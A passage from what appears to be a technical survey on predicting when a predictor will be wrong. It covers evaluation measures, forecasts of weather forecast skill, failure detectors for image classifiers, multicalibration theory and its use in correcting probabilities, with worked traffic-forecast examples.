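Unlike the other measures, accuracy treats a needless flag and an unflagged miss as equally bad. But the driver loses 20 minutes to an unflagged miss and only 4 to any warning. With no flags, the driver loses 5,000 minutes to the 250 misses. With the long jams flagged, the driver loses 1,600 minutes to warnings and 1,200 to the 60 remaining misses, a total of 2,800. The model with lower accuracy therefore saves 2,200 minutes. Accuracy is a sensible measure if the two mistakes do about the same harm, but even then only when the constant model's score is reported beside it.

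AUROC suits an early comparison of several risk scores for one base predictor, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. If users will see the risk as a percentage, the Brier score is better because it also penalizes inaccurate percentages. When people have to check the doubtful outputs, their time usually determines how many the system can withhold, and the most useful figure is the error rate among the rest. A clinic whose staff can recheck 400 of 1,000 scans needs the error rate on the other 600, or 60% coverage, and has little use for an average over every possible cut-off.

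These comparisons are misleading if the base predictor also changes. Suppose an engineer retrains the traffic service to produce its own error estimate, and the new version makes 50 more misses, all on long jams. Flagging long jams now catches 240 of 300 misses. The flag's AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.79, and its accuracy goes from 2 points below the baseline to 8 points above it (78% against 70%). Both measures improve even though the service got worse, because the extra misses occurred where the risk was already high and were therefore easy to detect.

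*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, points out that many methods for image classifiers alter the classifier when they add a confidence score, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. The paper recommends AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, we sort the predictions from most to least trusted, find the error rate among those kept at each level of coverage, and average the results. A system can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors as less trusted.

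We should also compare a selective system with its rivals on only the cases it accepts. Suppose the traffic service forecasts only short jams and is right 90% of the time, while a rival forecasts every jam and is right on 560 of 600 short ones and 240 of 400 long ones. The rival's overall accuracy is only 80%, but its accuracy on short jams is 93%. The first service looks better overall only because it withholds forecasts for long jams, which are harder to predict.

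### Forecasting forecast skill

Weather forecasters have worked on predicting misses for longer than anyone else. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) recounts how Anders Ångström used records of past errors in the 1920s to attach probabilities to frost forecasts. Interest grew once computer models could forecast several days ahead, because the quality of those forecasts varied so much from day to day. Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh took up the subject in *Forecasting forecast skill* (1986), at a workshop at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in Reading. The next year, Tennekes and colleagues gave the field its slogan: "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!" Here "skill" means how good a particular forecast turns out to be.

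In an early held-out test, Palmer and Tibaldi's *On the Prediction of Forecast Skill* (1988) fitted four sets of predictors to six winters of ten-day weather forecasts and tried them on a seventh. Slow changes in forecast quality were partly predictable, but much of the variation from one day to the next was not.

By 1990 the US National Meteorological Center was predicting the quality of its own forecasts every day, using a system described in *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993). The system scored each forecast by its anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed maps of departures from normal conditions. A score of 1 is perfect, and forecasters generally consider a forecast useful down to about 0.6. The system predicted this score separately for each region of the globe and each forecast length up to five and a half days. It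 refitted its equations every day to the previous 60 days.

For forecasts of North America three and a half days ahead, the average equation in spring 1993 was

$$\text{predicted score}=0.66\,G+0.12\,S+0.06\,P+0.08.$$

$G$ is the agreement between the American forecast and four others available by then: one each from Britain, Japan and the European Centre, and an average of the two latest American ones. $S$ measures how strongly the forecast departs from normal, and $P$ measures how closely it resembles present conditions. Agreement mattered most. It averaged 0.83 that spring, and a drop to 0.60 lowered the predicted score by about 0.15.

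The table shows how closely the predicted scores followed the actual ones that spring, as a correlation over the season.

| Region | 3.5 days ahead | 5.5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Japan | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Europe | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Based on the daily plots, Wobus and Kalnay thought a correlation above 0.4 was useful for predicting slow changes in forecast quality, and one above 0.6 for day-to-day changes. In a notable success in March 1993, the system correctly predicted that forecasts of a great blizzard on the American east coast would be good, which gave forecasters a reason to trust a very unusual forecast.

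Europe's figures were low because forecasts there were consistently good, which left less variation in quality to predict. Predictions of forecast quality did better in the tropics, where forecasts were worse and more uneven. The same applies well beyond weather. If a traffic forecaster is right 98% of the time, a reliability model has very little variation to predict.

### Why even a perfect model of error looks weak

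Wobus and Kalnay called predicting forecast skill "a very difficult problem". They discuss a simulation by Barker (1991) that made the task artificially easy. The forecasting model was a perfect copy of the simulated atmosphere, and about a hundred alternative forecasts showed how uncertain each day was. Even so, the correlation between the spread of those forecasts and the actual error was only 0.35 to 0.55 over the first ten days. Because the atmosphere follows only one of its possible paths, a forecast can turn out to be accurate even on an uncertain day.

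Roulston compares three signals of forecast error, using the European Centre's forecasts over North America in 2004. For four-day forecasts of the height of a mid-level pressure surface, the size of the error had a correlation of 0.43 with the spread among 51 forecasts, 0.27 with the average error over the most recent 30 forecasts, and 0.25 with how steeply the forecast field changed from place to place. Roulston explains that such correlations are limited because each signal can only indicate how wide the range of likely errors is, and the actual error is a single draw from that range. Roulston cites work by Houtekamer (1993) suggesting that the correlation would reach at most about 0.8, even in ideal conditions.

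The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Suppose errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ changes from day to day, and a model knows $\sigma$ exactly. Let $v$ be the standard deviation of $\sigma$ divided by its average. The correlation between $\sigma$ and the size of the actual error is then approximately

$$\frac{0.8\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+0.36}}.$$

If $\sigma$ averages 10 minutes and typically varies by 5 minutes, then $v$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.51. No model could do better, because this one already has all the available information. As $v$ grows, the correlation approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. A correlation of 0.43 could therefore come from an excellent model of a system whose $\sigma$ varies little, or a mediocre model of one whose $\sigma$ varies a lot.

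Roulston sorted the forecasts by each signal and averaged the errors in successive blocks of 1,000, so that most of the luck canceled out. The average error rose almost linearly with the spread, and over a wider range than with the other two signals. The average error over the last 30 days, which takes very little computation, was also informative, partly because some places are always harder to forecast than others. That average is a second baseline for reliability models. A model that has only learned which bottlenecks are difficult will separate risky forecasts from safe ones across a whole city, but it won't help a driver who uses the same bottleneck every day.

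### The Warn-on-Forecast study

Potvin, Flora and colleagues faced the problem of baselines directly in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Convection-Allowing Ensemble Forecast Skill* (2024). Their base predictor was the Warn-on-Forecast System of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, which forecasts thunderstorms up to six hours ahead. It runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, on a grid with points 3 kilometers apart. Such ensembles tend to be overconfident because their forecasts are too similar, and the spread among the forecasts is only weakly related to the error.

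The team used 106 days of storms from the springs of 2017 to 2021. For every storm on the radar, they drew one box around its present position and another around its estimated position one, two or three hours later. The reliability model had to predict how well the system's forecast of the radar image in the later box would match the real image. The team scored the match at several rain intensities and with several allowances for small errors in a storm's position, then averaged the scores. They labelled the worst 20% of forecasts "poor", the middle 60% "fair" and the best 20% "good".

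They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both were adapted to account for the order of the three classes. Cutting the inputs from 323 to 10 or 15 reduced the models' skill only modestly, which supports the impression from JamBayes that a few well-chosen variables provide most of the information.

For comparison, the team built two baselines, each with a single input. One used how accurately the system represented the storm at the start of the forecast, on the assumption that a system doing well now will keep doing well. The other used the spread of the ensemble, with the best measure of spread among the many the team examined. The team fitted both with the same kind of regression as the full model, so the comparison tests the extra inputs rather than the fitting method.

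A model that labeled every forecast "fair" would be right 60% of the time. Potvin and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels within each class and gives that constant answer a score of only one-third. Both learned models substantially outperformed the baselines on balanced accuracy and AUROC. They were best at identifying poor forecasts, where a warning matters most, and rarely classified one as good. Their predicted probabilities generally matched the observed frequencies. Logistic regression did about as well as the random forest, and the team preferred it because it was simpler and faster.

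However, the labels are relative, so one forecast in five is "poor" by definition, no matter how accurate the system is. A forecaster who sees a "poor" label learns that this forecast will probably be worse than usual, but still has to know whether the system's usual forecasts are good enough.

### Predicting the size of the error or its direction

Newer weather studies show the benefit of predicting more than a class. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) keeps the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast position and uses a network to predict the size and shape of an uncertainty region around it. The study tested each year from 2013 to 2023 with a network trained on the other years. In October 2016, the network gave Hurricane Nicole a wider region than Hurricane Matthew, and Nicole did prove harder to forecast. Two storms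 can't establish how reliable the method is, and the network tested on 2016 had also trained on later seasons, which weren't available at the time.

If a model can also predict the direction of an error, the system should correct the forecast. In *Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks*, Evans and Sulia (2025) trained networks on the errors of a US weather model at ground stations in New York and Oklahoma. They report average improvements over the original forecasts of 48% for precipitation, 25% for temperature and 15% for wind. The networks were better at detecting when the model had forecast too much rain than when it had forecast too little. After such a correction, the remaining misses are those whose direction the network couldn't predict, so a reliability model has to learn to predict a new and probably harder set of misses.

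Which forecasts miss also depends on the base predictor. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) counts "busts", six-day forecasts with an anomaly correlation below 40%, over Europe, North America and East Asia. A physics-based model steered by machine-learned forecasts had far fewer busts than the same model without steering, and about as many as a purely machine-learned model. But the steered and the machine-learned forecasts didn't necessarily fail on the same dates. A reliability model trained on the busts of one could therefore give warnings on the wrong days when applied to the other.

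### Failure detectors for images

In image classification, the baseline is harder to beat than a constant answer, because a classifier's softmax probability already ranks its predictions quite well by how likely they are to be correct. Separate groups had been testing similar methods on different tasks, often without comparing them, until Jaeger and colleagues published the largest early comparison in 2022. Their benchmark covered six image datasets and several kinds of change between training and use, such as blurred images, new hospitals and new animal breeds.

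The table shows AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage, as a percentage for three of the methods with a conventional image network. "Averaged softmax" runs the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. ConfidNet is the second network that learns to estimate the probability of the true category.

| Test images | Softmax | Averaged softmax | ConfidNet |
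|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 6.23% | 5.26% | 14.3% |
| Tumor slides, same hospitals | 1.01% | 0.69% | 0.50% |
| Tumor slides, new hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.30% | 8.14% | 8.88% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 7.02% | 6.70% | 7.27% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 28.9% | 26.9% | 29.0% |

ConfidNet was the best of the three on the tumor slides, though results there varied so much between runs that the team averaged ten runs. On the wildlife cameras it more than doubled the average error. Two other learned detectors were just as uneven. A designer who tested ConfidNet only on tumor slides could have adopted it with good reason and still had poor results on wildlife cameras.

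The two CIFAR collections show why the choice of measure matters. ConfidNet ranked errors better than averaged softmax on both, as measured by AUROC and as originally reported. But averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, which left fewer errors to detect, and averaged softmax had the lower AURC on both collections. Users would have met fewer undetected errors with averaged softmax.

Rounding also put softmax at a disadvantage. When a classifier is very confident, many of its top probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, and their order is lost. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, this affected about 82% of the scores on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC of plain softmax from 0.86 to 0.95. If a learned detector beat softmax by less than that difference on a similar network, its lead may have been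 due entirely to rounding.

The vision transformer also made a bigger difference than any of the detectors. On CIFAR-100, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 92% and cut the AURC of plain softmax from 7.02% to 1.42%. It ranked errors about as well as the older network did, so nearly all the improvement came from making fewer errors. Both networks are now old and the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but a reliability model still has to beat a carefully computed softmax score on several kinds of data to be worth adding.

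### The distance from a perfect ranking

Baselines show how much a reliability model adds, but not how much is left to gain. For that we need an upper limit. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use an imaginary system that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the base predictor's accuracy is $a$ and the system accepts a share $c$ of cases, the accuracy on accepted cases is

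$$\text{limit}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\[2pt] a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

The invented traffic service gets 75% of its forecasts right, so it could in principle accept 60% of them and never be wrong. At 90% coverage, its accuracy could be at most 0.75/0.9, or 83%. Flagging the long jams gives 90% accuracy at 60% coverage, 10 points below the limit of 100%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Rabanser and Papernot prove that this gap is no larger than the sum of several terms:

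$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\text{chance}+\text{base predictor}+\text{ranking}+\text{sampling}+\text{other}.$$

The chance term covers outcomes that nobody could predict from the available information. The next term is larger when the base predictor does worse than the best possible one on the accepted cases. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by not accepting the cases the predictor is most likely to get right. Sampling error comes from testing on limited data, and the rest includes incomplete training and differences between the training data and the real world.

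Only the ranking term comes from the reliability model's mistakes. Suppose the length of the blocked road is the only thing that affects the risk. The service then accepts exactly the right forecasts at 60% coverage, so its ranking term is zero. It is still 10 points below the limit, because one short jam in ten produces a miss for reasons the reliability model can't detect. A better reliability model couldn't close that gap, but better traffic forecasts or new kinds of information might close some of it.

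The terms are hard to separate in practice. For example, a larger network often improves both the answers and their ranking. But the split helps explain the results of an experiment on CIFAR-100. Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme, to three networks. Calibration improved each time, but the gap hardly changed because the correction leaves the predictions in nearly the same order. Averaging five separately trained networks closed more of the gap than anything else they tried, because it moved some wrong predictions down the ranking. They didn't include a separately trained reliability model in the comparison, although they recommend scores learned from a network's internal features as another way to change the order.

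## When does a second model know more than the base predictor's own confidence?

A base predictor's self-estimate is the error that its stated probabilities imply. Because it changes from case to case, it is a harder baseline for a reliability model to beat than a constant answer. Gollakota and colleagues showed that, broadly, a reliability model can beat it if and only if the base predictor's probabilities are wrong in a pattern that the reliability model can detect.

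### The error that a stated probability implies

The theory measures error with a proper loss, meaning one that forecasters minimize on average by stating the probability they believe. Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, is proper, but the absolute difference, $|y-p|$, isn't, because it can reward exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average absolute difference of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

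Suppose the base predictor states $p$ and the event really happens with probability $q$. The squared loss is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the average is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(q-p)(1-2p).$$

The first term on the right is the self-estimate, the average loss if the stated probability were correct. The second term is the error in the self-estimate. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.7$, the self-estimate is 0.09, but the actual average loss is 0.25.

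The table applies the formula to five cases. The last two columns use hits and misses instead of squared loss, for a service that answers "jammed" whenever it states a probability of 0.5 or more.

| Stated probability | True probability | Squared loss, self-estimate | Squared loss, actual | Misses, self-estimate | Misses, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 30% | 10% |
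| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 10% |

At $p=0.5$ the factor $1-2p$ is zero. The squared loss is then 0.25 whether or not the road jams, so a second model that predicts squared loss can't improve on the self-estimate, even if the road jams nine times in ten and 0.5 is a very poor forecast. At 0.48 or 0.52 it can improve only slightly. This limit comes from the choice of loss. In the last two rows, a model trained on hits and misses could still learn that the real risk is 30% or 10% instead of the implied 50%.

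Other smooth proper losses follow the same pattern. If $H(p)$ is the self-estimate and $H'(p)$ is its slope, the average loss is

$$H(p)+(q-p)\,H'(p).$$

The predictor's estimate of its own loss is most misleading when the stated probability $p$ is far from the true one and the slope of $H$ is steep at $p$. For the squared loss, $H(p)=p(1-p)$ and $H'(p)=1-2p$, so the slope is steepest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

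### Calibration within groups

A service can be calibrated overall and still have a misleading self-estimate for every forecast. Suppose it gives an 80% chance of a jam on 200 afternoons, 100 on school days and 100 in the school holidays. The road jams on 95 of the school days and 65 of the holidays, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The service's self-estimate of its squared loss is 0.16 every time, but the actual loss averages 0.07 on school days and 0.25 in the holidays.

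Gopalan and Hu explain that calibration gives a guarantee only on average over a whole population, and describe multicalibration as a stronger requirement. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies within every group. The groups may overlap, so a rainy school day belongs to both "rain" and "school day". The idea came from fairness research, where a predictor can be right on average overall but consistently wrong about a minority. The traffic service above is calibrated, but it isn't multicalibrated for any collection that includes "school holidays".

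Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give a real example of such canceling errors in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They scored a language model's answers to exam questions by how likely each was to be correct, and calibrated the scores within each topic. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the scores looked fine. But the model had written out its reasoning before each answer. When that reasoning considered several plausible options, the final answer was correct only 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The percentages imply that the first group had only about 34 answers, but a 40-point gap is too large to be mostly luck.

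### Why better loss prediction means a calibration failure

Let $\ell$ be the loss that the base predictor actually incurs on a case, $s$ its self-estimate, and $g$ the second model's estimate of the loss. Gollakota and colleagues measure the second model's advantage by how much closer its estimates come, in squared error:

$$\text{Adv}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-s)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-g)^2\big].$$

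For a yes-or-no outcome and a proper loss, $\ell-s$ is exactly $(y-p)H'(p)$. If we write $d=g-s$ for the second model's departure from the self-estimate and expand the squares, we get

$$\text{Adv}=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,H'(p)\,d\,\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big].$$

The subtracted term is never negative, so the advantage is positive only if the first term is, which requires the base predictor's errors, $y-p$, to tend to go in the same direction as $H'(p)\,d$. The second model computes $d$ from information available before the outcome, so $H'(p)\,d$ then identifies cases where the stated probabilities are predictably too high or too low. An advantage for the second model therefore implies a failure of multicalibration in the base predictor.

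The argument also works in reverse. Suppose some pattern $d$, never larger than 1 in size, gives $\mathbb{E}[(y-p)H'(p)\,d\,]=m$. A second model can then output $s+m\,d$, and by the same formula its advantage is at least $2m^2-m^2=m^2$. Together, the two halves give the theorem, which Rabanser and Papernot restate as

$$\tfrac12\max_{F}\text{Adv}\;\le\;\text{MCE}\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{F'}\text{Adv}}.$$

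$F$ is the family of possible second models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The multicalibration error (MCE) is the largest calibration failure among the patterns that $F$ can express. $F'$ is $F$ with mixtures of its members and the self-estimate added.

On the 200 afternoons, the best second model with access to the school calendar outputs 0.07 on school days and 0.25 in the holidays, which are 0.09 below and 0.09 above the self-estimate. Its advantage is 0.0081. The calibration failure along this pattern is also 0.0081, which is between half the advantage (0.004) and the square root of the advantage (0.09).

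The square root makes the reverse direction much weaker. A calibration failure of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, and an engineer with few test cases might not be able to tell that from noise.

The theorem holds separately for each amount of information that the second model might have:

| Information available to the second model | What an advantage reveals | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
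| Only the stated probability | Ordinary miscalibration, such as events given 90% that happen 70% of the time | Relabel the probabilities |
| The input features as well | Miscalibration in a group that the input identifies, such as school holidays | Adjust the probabilities group by group |
| A further representation of the case | Miscalibration in a group that only the representation identifies | Retrain the output layer, or add the missing information |

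The proof assumes yes-or-no outcomes and a proper, bounded loss. Its averages are over the whole population of cases, so in practice the data must be plentiful and resemble the cases the predictor will be used on. The result also depends on the family $F$. If a logistic regression can't beat the self-estimate, a larger network with the same inputs still might, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the base predictor is multicalibrated.

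### Tests on real predictors

In experiments, Gollakota and colleagues found a robust positive correlation between a predictor's multicalibration error and how well a trained loss predictor performed. The theorem implies this relationship, but its two bounds are far apart, so the experiments add evidence that it holds for errors of the size seen in practice.

Rabanser and Papernot adapted the theory to image classifiers with many categories. They trained a base network on 80% of the training images. After each pass through those images, they used the remaining 20% to train a small second network to predict from the base network's 512 internal features whether each answer was wrong. They compared the second network's squared error on test images with that of the self-estimate, which was one minus the base network's largest softmax probability.

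They repeated the test for four kinds of base predictor: plain softmax, softmax with temperature scaling, a network whose training method relabels uncertain images, and an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten easy categories, the second network's advantage hardly grew during training for any of them. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for plain and temperature-scaled softmax, but not for the other two. On photographs of car models, it grew for every base predictor except the ensemble.

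Temperature scaling adjusts every probability by the same rule, so it can't correct errors that differ between groups of similar images. That probably explains why there was still so much for the second network to learn after temperature scaling. The pattern may also help explain why learned failure detectors such as ConfidNet beat softmax on some image datasets and not on others.

Rabanser and Papernot's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a classifier is effectively optimal whenever the second network can't improve on its self-estimate. Their plots show how much the second network's advantage changed after the first pass, so a flat curve could hide an advantage that was there from the start. For the ensemble, they averaged the internal features of five separately trained networks. The same feature can mean different things in different networks, so averaging may have destroyed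 information that the second network needed.

### Correcting the base predictor instead

If the second model has the same information as the base predictor but predicts the base predictor's errors better than the base predictor's own confidence does, it has identified cases where the base predictor's probabilities need correcting. An engineer could then correct those probabilities and drop the second model.

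Horvitz and colleagues' main goal was to improve JamBayes's base predictor, and they took the accuracy of their reliability models as a sign that boosting could do this. They planned to report on boosting in another paper.

However, they compared the reliability models' accuracy with marginal accuracy, not with the base predictor's self-estimate, so the result doesn't show that the base predictor had anything to correct. Suppose the Bayesian network forecasts that a jam will clear in 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30. If that bell curve is exactly right, the forecast will miss the 15-minute tolerance 62% of the time, and no other forecast in minutes would do better. A reliability model that learns to flag such jams will beat marginal accuracy, but it will only have learned what the standard deviation already implied.

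Correcting a real calibration failure can be very simple. Fedorova and colleagues use a method that finds the combination of group and stated probability with the most damaging error, replaces that probability with the observed frequency, and repeats until no large errors remain. Each replacement lowers the Brier score by the share of cases affected times the square of the gap. For the traffic service, changing 80% to 95% on school days and to 65% in the holidays lowers the score by $0.5\times0.15^2$ each, which together takes it from 0.16 to 0.1375.

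After this correction, the service still answers "jammed" on all 200 afternoons and is wrong on 5 school days and 35 holidays. But its probabilities now separate the safe forecasts from the risky ones, so a reliability model with the same information would add nothing. The correction changes an answer only when the true probability is on the other side of one half from the service's original probability. If the road had jammed on just 40 of the 100 holidays, the corrected service would have answered "open" on every holiday and been wrong 40 times instead of 60.

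Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, using two sets of exam questions and two sets of factual questions. They corrected the estimated probability that each answer was right and left the language model unchanged. The theorem applies to this reliability estimate as it does to any other yes-or-no predictor. They formed the groups from the question's topic and from another language model's answers to fixed questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives Brier scores on answers not used for fitting.

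| Information used to correct the score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Original score | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Original score and topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Original score and reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which uses only the original score. Engineers should probably do that first, since it is the simplest correction and needs the least data. After that, information about the reasoning helped more than the topic on three of the four collections, the exception being PopQA, where the topic helped more. The researchers prove that adding groups can help only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones don't, and note that even then improvement isn't guaranteed.

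### Repair on a large scale

Listing the groups by hand is impractical when a predictor has hundreds of inputs. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a method developed mostly at Meta, needs only the input features. It gives those features and the base predictor's probability to a boosting program that builds many small decision trees. The trees learn where the probability is too high or too low and by how much. For example, one branch might cover holidays on which the base predictor's probability is above 75%.

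One round of correction is often not enough. If the first round lowers some forecasts from 80% to 65%, they join others already at 65%, and the combined group may be miscalibrated in a new way. The program therefore repeats the correction with the corrected probabilities as inputs, and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round increases that loss, the program keeps the base predictor's original probabilities.

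On eleven public datasets, including ones for predicting income and loan default, the method reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%. The base predictor was a logistic regression, so some of the improvement may have come simply from adding trees, which can represent more complicated patterns.

The results from Meta's own systems are more persuasive because the base predictors were already strong. Tax and colleagues took 27 models that were serving live traffic, all boosted trees with Platt scaling, and ran controlled comparisons of each against a version corrected by MCGrad. The corrected version was significantly better for 24 of them. Platt scaling uses only the model's predicted probability, while MCGrad also uses the input, so most of these models had errors that ordinary calibration couldn't remove.

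On a second platform, the team compared test results for 120 models with and without the method. Log loss, a proper loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, improved for 88.7% of them, and ECE improved for 86%. But ECE rose by at least 7.6% for a tenth of the models, and in a later round with 65 models, it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. The team inspected some of the models that got worse and traced most of these cases to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. A reliability model trained on the wrong population would have the same problem.

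### Reasons to keep the second model

The simplest reason is that many base predictors are closed. Their users can't retrain them or add boosting inside them, but can still correct their output. Fedorova and colleagues' method and MCGrad both leave the base predictor unchanged and adjust the probability afterwards. For yes-or-no outcomes, the corrected probability also gives the risk of a miss, so such a correction differs little in practice from a reliability model. If the closed system gives only an answer, there is no probability to correct, and a separate model has to estimate the risk from scratch.

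Fitting a small reliability model takes far less computation than retraining a large network, and it leaves a tested system unchanged. Retraining changes which cases the base predictor gets wrong, so engineers would have to rebuild the tagged case library before they could trust any warnings about the new version. But adjusting the base predictor's output also takes little computation. In one test, MCGrad took about 20 millionths of a second per prediction, even with 1,000 groups to protect.

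The second model may also have information that the base predictor never received, such as patients' medical records at a hospital that uses an outside X-ray classifier. If some patients have old scars that look like pneumonia, the second model can learn from their records that the classifier's "pneumonia" answers are often wrong for them. By the theorem, the classifier is miscalibrated with respect to the medical records, but its developers couldn't have corrected this without those records.

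Recognizing a likely error doesn't always reveal the right answer, especially when there are more than two options. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 200 species of bird and gives 90% to "willow warbler" for a photograph taken against the sun. A second model might have learned that such answers are right only 55% of the time. The classifier's confidence should fall to 55%, but willow warbler is still the best answer, and the remaining 45% could belong to any of the other 199 species. Flagging the answer and asking the user for another photograph would help more than changing the answer.

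In that case, correcting the base predictor is compatible with warning the user, because the corrected confidence can trigger the flag. It makes little difference to the user whether the lessons from past misses are built into the base predictor, a correction to its output or a separate model, as long as somebody has learned them.

### The dilemma of a second head

A second model is hardest to justify when it is a second head on the base predictor's network, a popular design in which the answer head and the loss head receive the same internal features. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem implies that the loss head can beat the self-estimate only if those features contain information that would improve the answer head's probabilities, in which case the engineer should improve the answer head. Once the answer head makes the best possible use of the features, the loss head can do no better than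 repeat the self-estimate.

In practice, answer heads are often imperfect. One that has partly memorized its training data will be too confident on new cases, and a loss head trained on held-out data can learn this. An engineer could instead recalibrate the answer head on the same data, but might prefer a second head because it leaves the answers unchanged.

In some tasks, the base predictor doesn't estimate the loss that users care about. For example, a program that outlines tumors may give a probability for each pixel without estimating how well the whole outline will overlap with the true one. The theorem's comparison doesn't directly apply there, because the user would first have to derive a self-estimate from the pixel probabilities. A second head is a reasonable way to provide the missing estimate.

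A further question for language models is whether their internal features contain information about errors that an outside model couldn't get from the question and answer.

### Choosing another predictor

A prediction of error is more useful when another answer is available. *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees* (Ortega, Koppel and Argamon, 2001) trains a "referee" for each of several classifiers, a reliability model that describes where that classifier can be trusted. For each new case, the system uses the answer from the classifier rated most reliable. If two traffic models disagree and their estimated risks of error are 35% and 10%, the system uses the second model's forecast, even if the first is better on average.

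This was significantly more effective than several kinds of voting in the domains they tested. Voting counts every classifier on every case, so a majority that is weak on some kind of case can outvote the one classifier that handles it well. Accuracy rose greatly when the referees also received the classifiers' intermediate results, which fits the theorem's third level, where a further representation can reveal errors that the input features alone don't.

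Referees need better calibration than a reliability model that only ranks one predictor's outputs, because their risk estimates are compared across classifiers. If one referee understates every risk of error by half, its classifier will be chosen too often, even if the referee ranks that classifier's own cases perfectly.

In *Delegating Classifiers*, Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo have the first classifier answer only the cases that are easy for it. It delegates the rest to a second classifier, which is trained on them and can delegate to a third, and so on. The system was slightly less accurate than established methods such as boosting and bagging (training many versions on random samples of the data and combining their votes), but it had practical advantages. Each classifier learned from fewer examples than the one before, and every answer came from a single classifier, which made it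 easier to understand.

In delegation, the first classifier passes on only the cases it is unsure about, so its confident errors never reach the second classifier. A separately trained referee could catch some of those errors, but it would need its own labelled cases.

### Vetoing trades

In finance, Marcos López de Prado proposed meta-labeling, in which a first model predicts whether a price will rise or fall and a second estimates whether that prediction is reliable enough to trade on. If it isn't, the only alternative may be not to trade. That can still be valuable, because a trader who stays out only misses an opportunity instead of risking a loss on a wrong trade.

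In *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) tested the idea on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their base predictor was Chronos, a general forecasting model that they had further trained on 20 large stocks. The second model learned from Chronos's past predictions. In the table, precision is the share of predicted moves that happened, and recall is the share of real moves that the system predicted.

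| | Precision, rises | Recall, rises | Precision, falls | Recall, falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos alone | 55% | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| Chronos with veto | 70% | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The veto removed most of Chronos's false predictions of a rise, but also most of its correct ones. For every 100 real rises, Chronos alone predicted 52, along with about 43 that didn't happen. With the veto, the system predicted 7 real rises and about 3 false ones.

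Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each trade gains or loses, and Isufaj and colleagues don't report profits. They also give percentages without the number of trades. With so few predictions left, the 83% precision for falls could be based on a handful of cases.

The comparison also lacks the baseline that Gollakota and colleagues' theory requires, which is Chronos filtered by its own confidence. Chronos alone was scored on every forecast, while the combined system could skip some. A trader could instead have kept only the forecasts for which most of Chronos's predicted price range lay on one side of the current price. If that rule had raised precision to 70% at the same recall, the second model would have added nothing to Chronos's own confidence.

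## Can the correctness of language models' answers be predicted?

Engineers can train a reliability model on a record of a language model's right and wrong answers, much as the JamBayes team did with traffic forecasts. Researchers call this a correctness model. The best ones predict errors better than a language model's own stated confidence does, but researchers disagree about whether a language model has any information about its errors that an outside model can't get.

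### Tagging free-text answers

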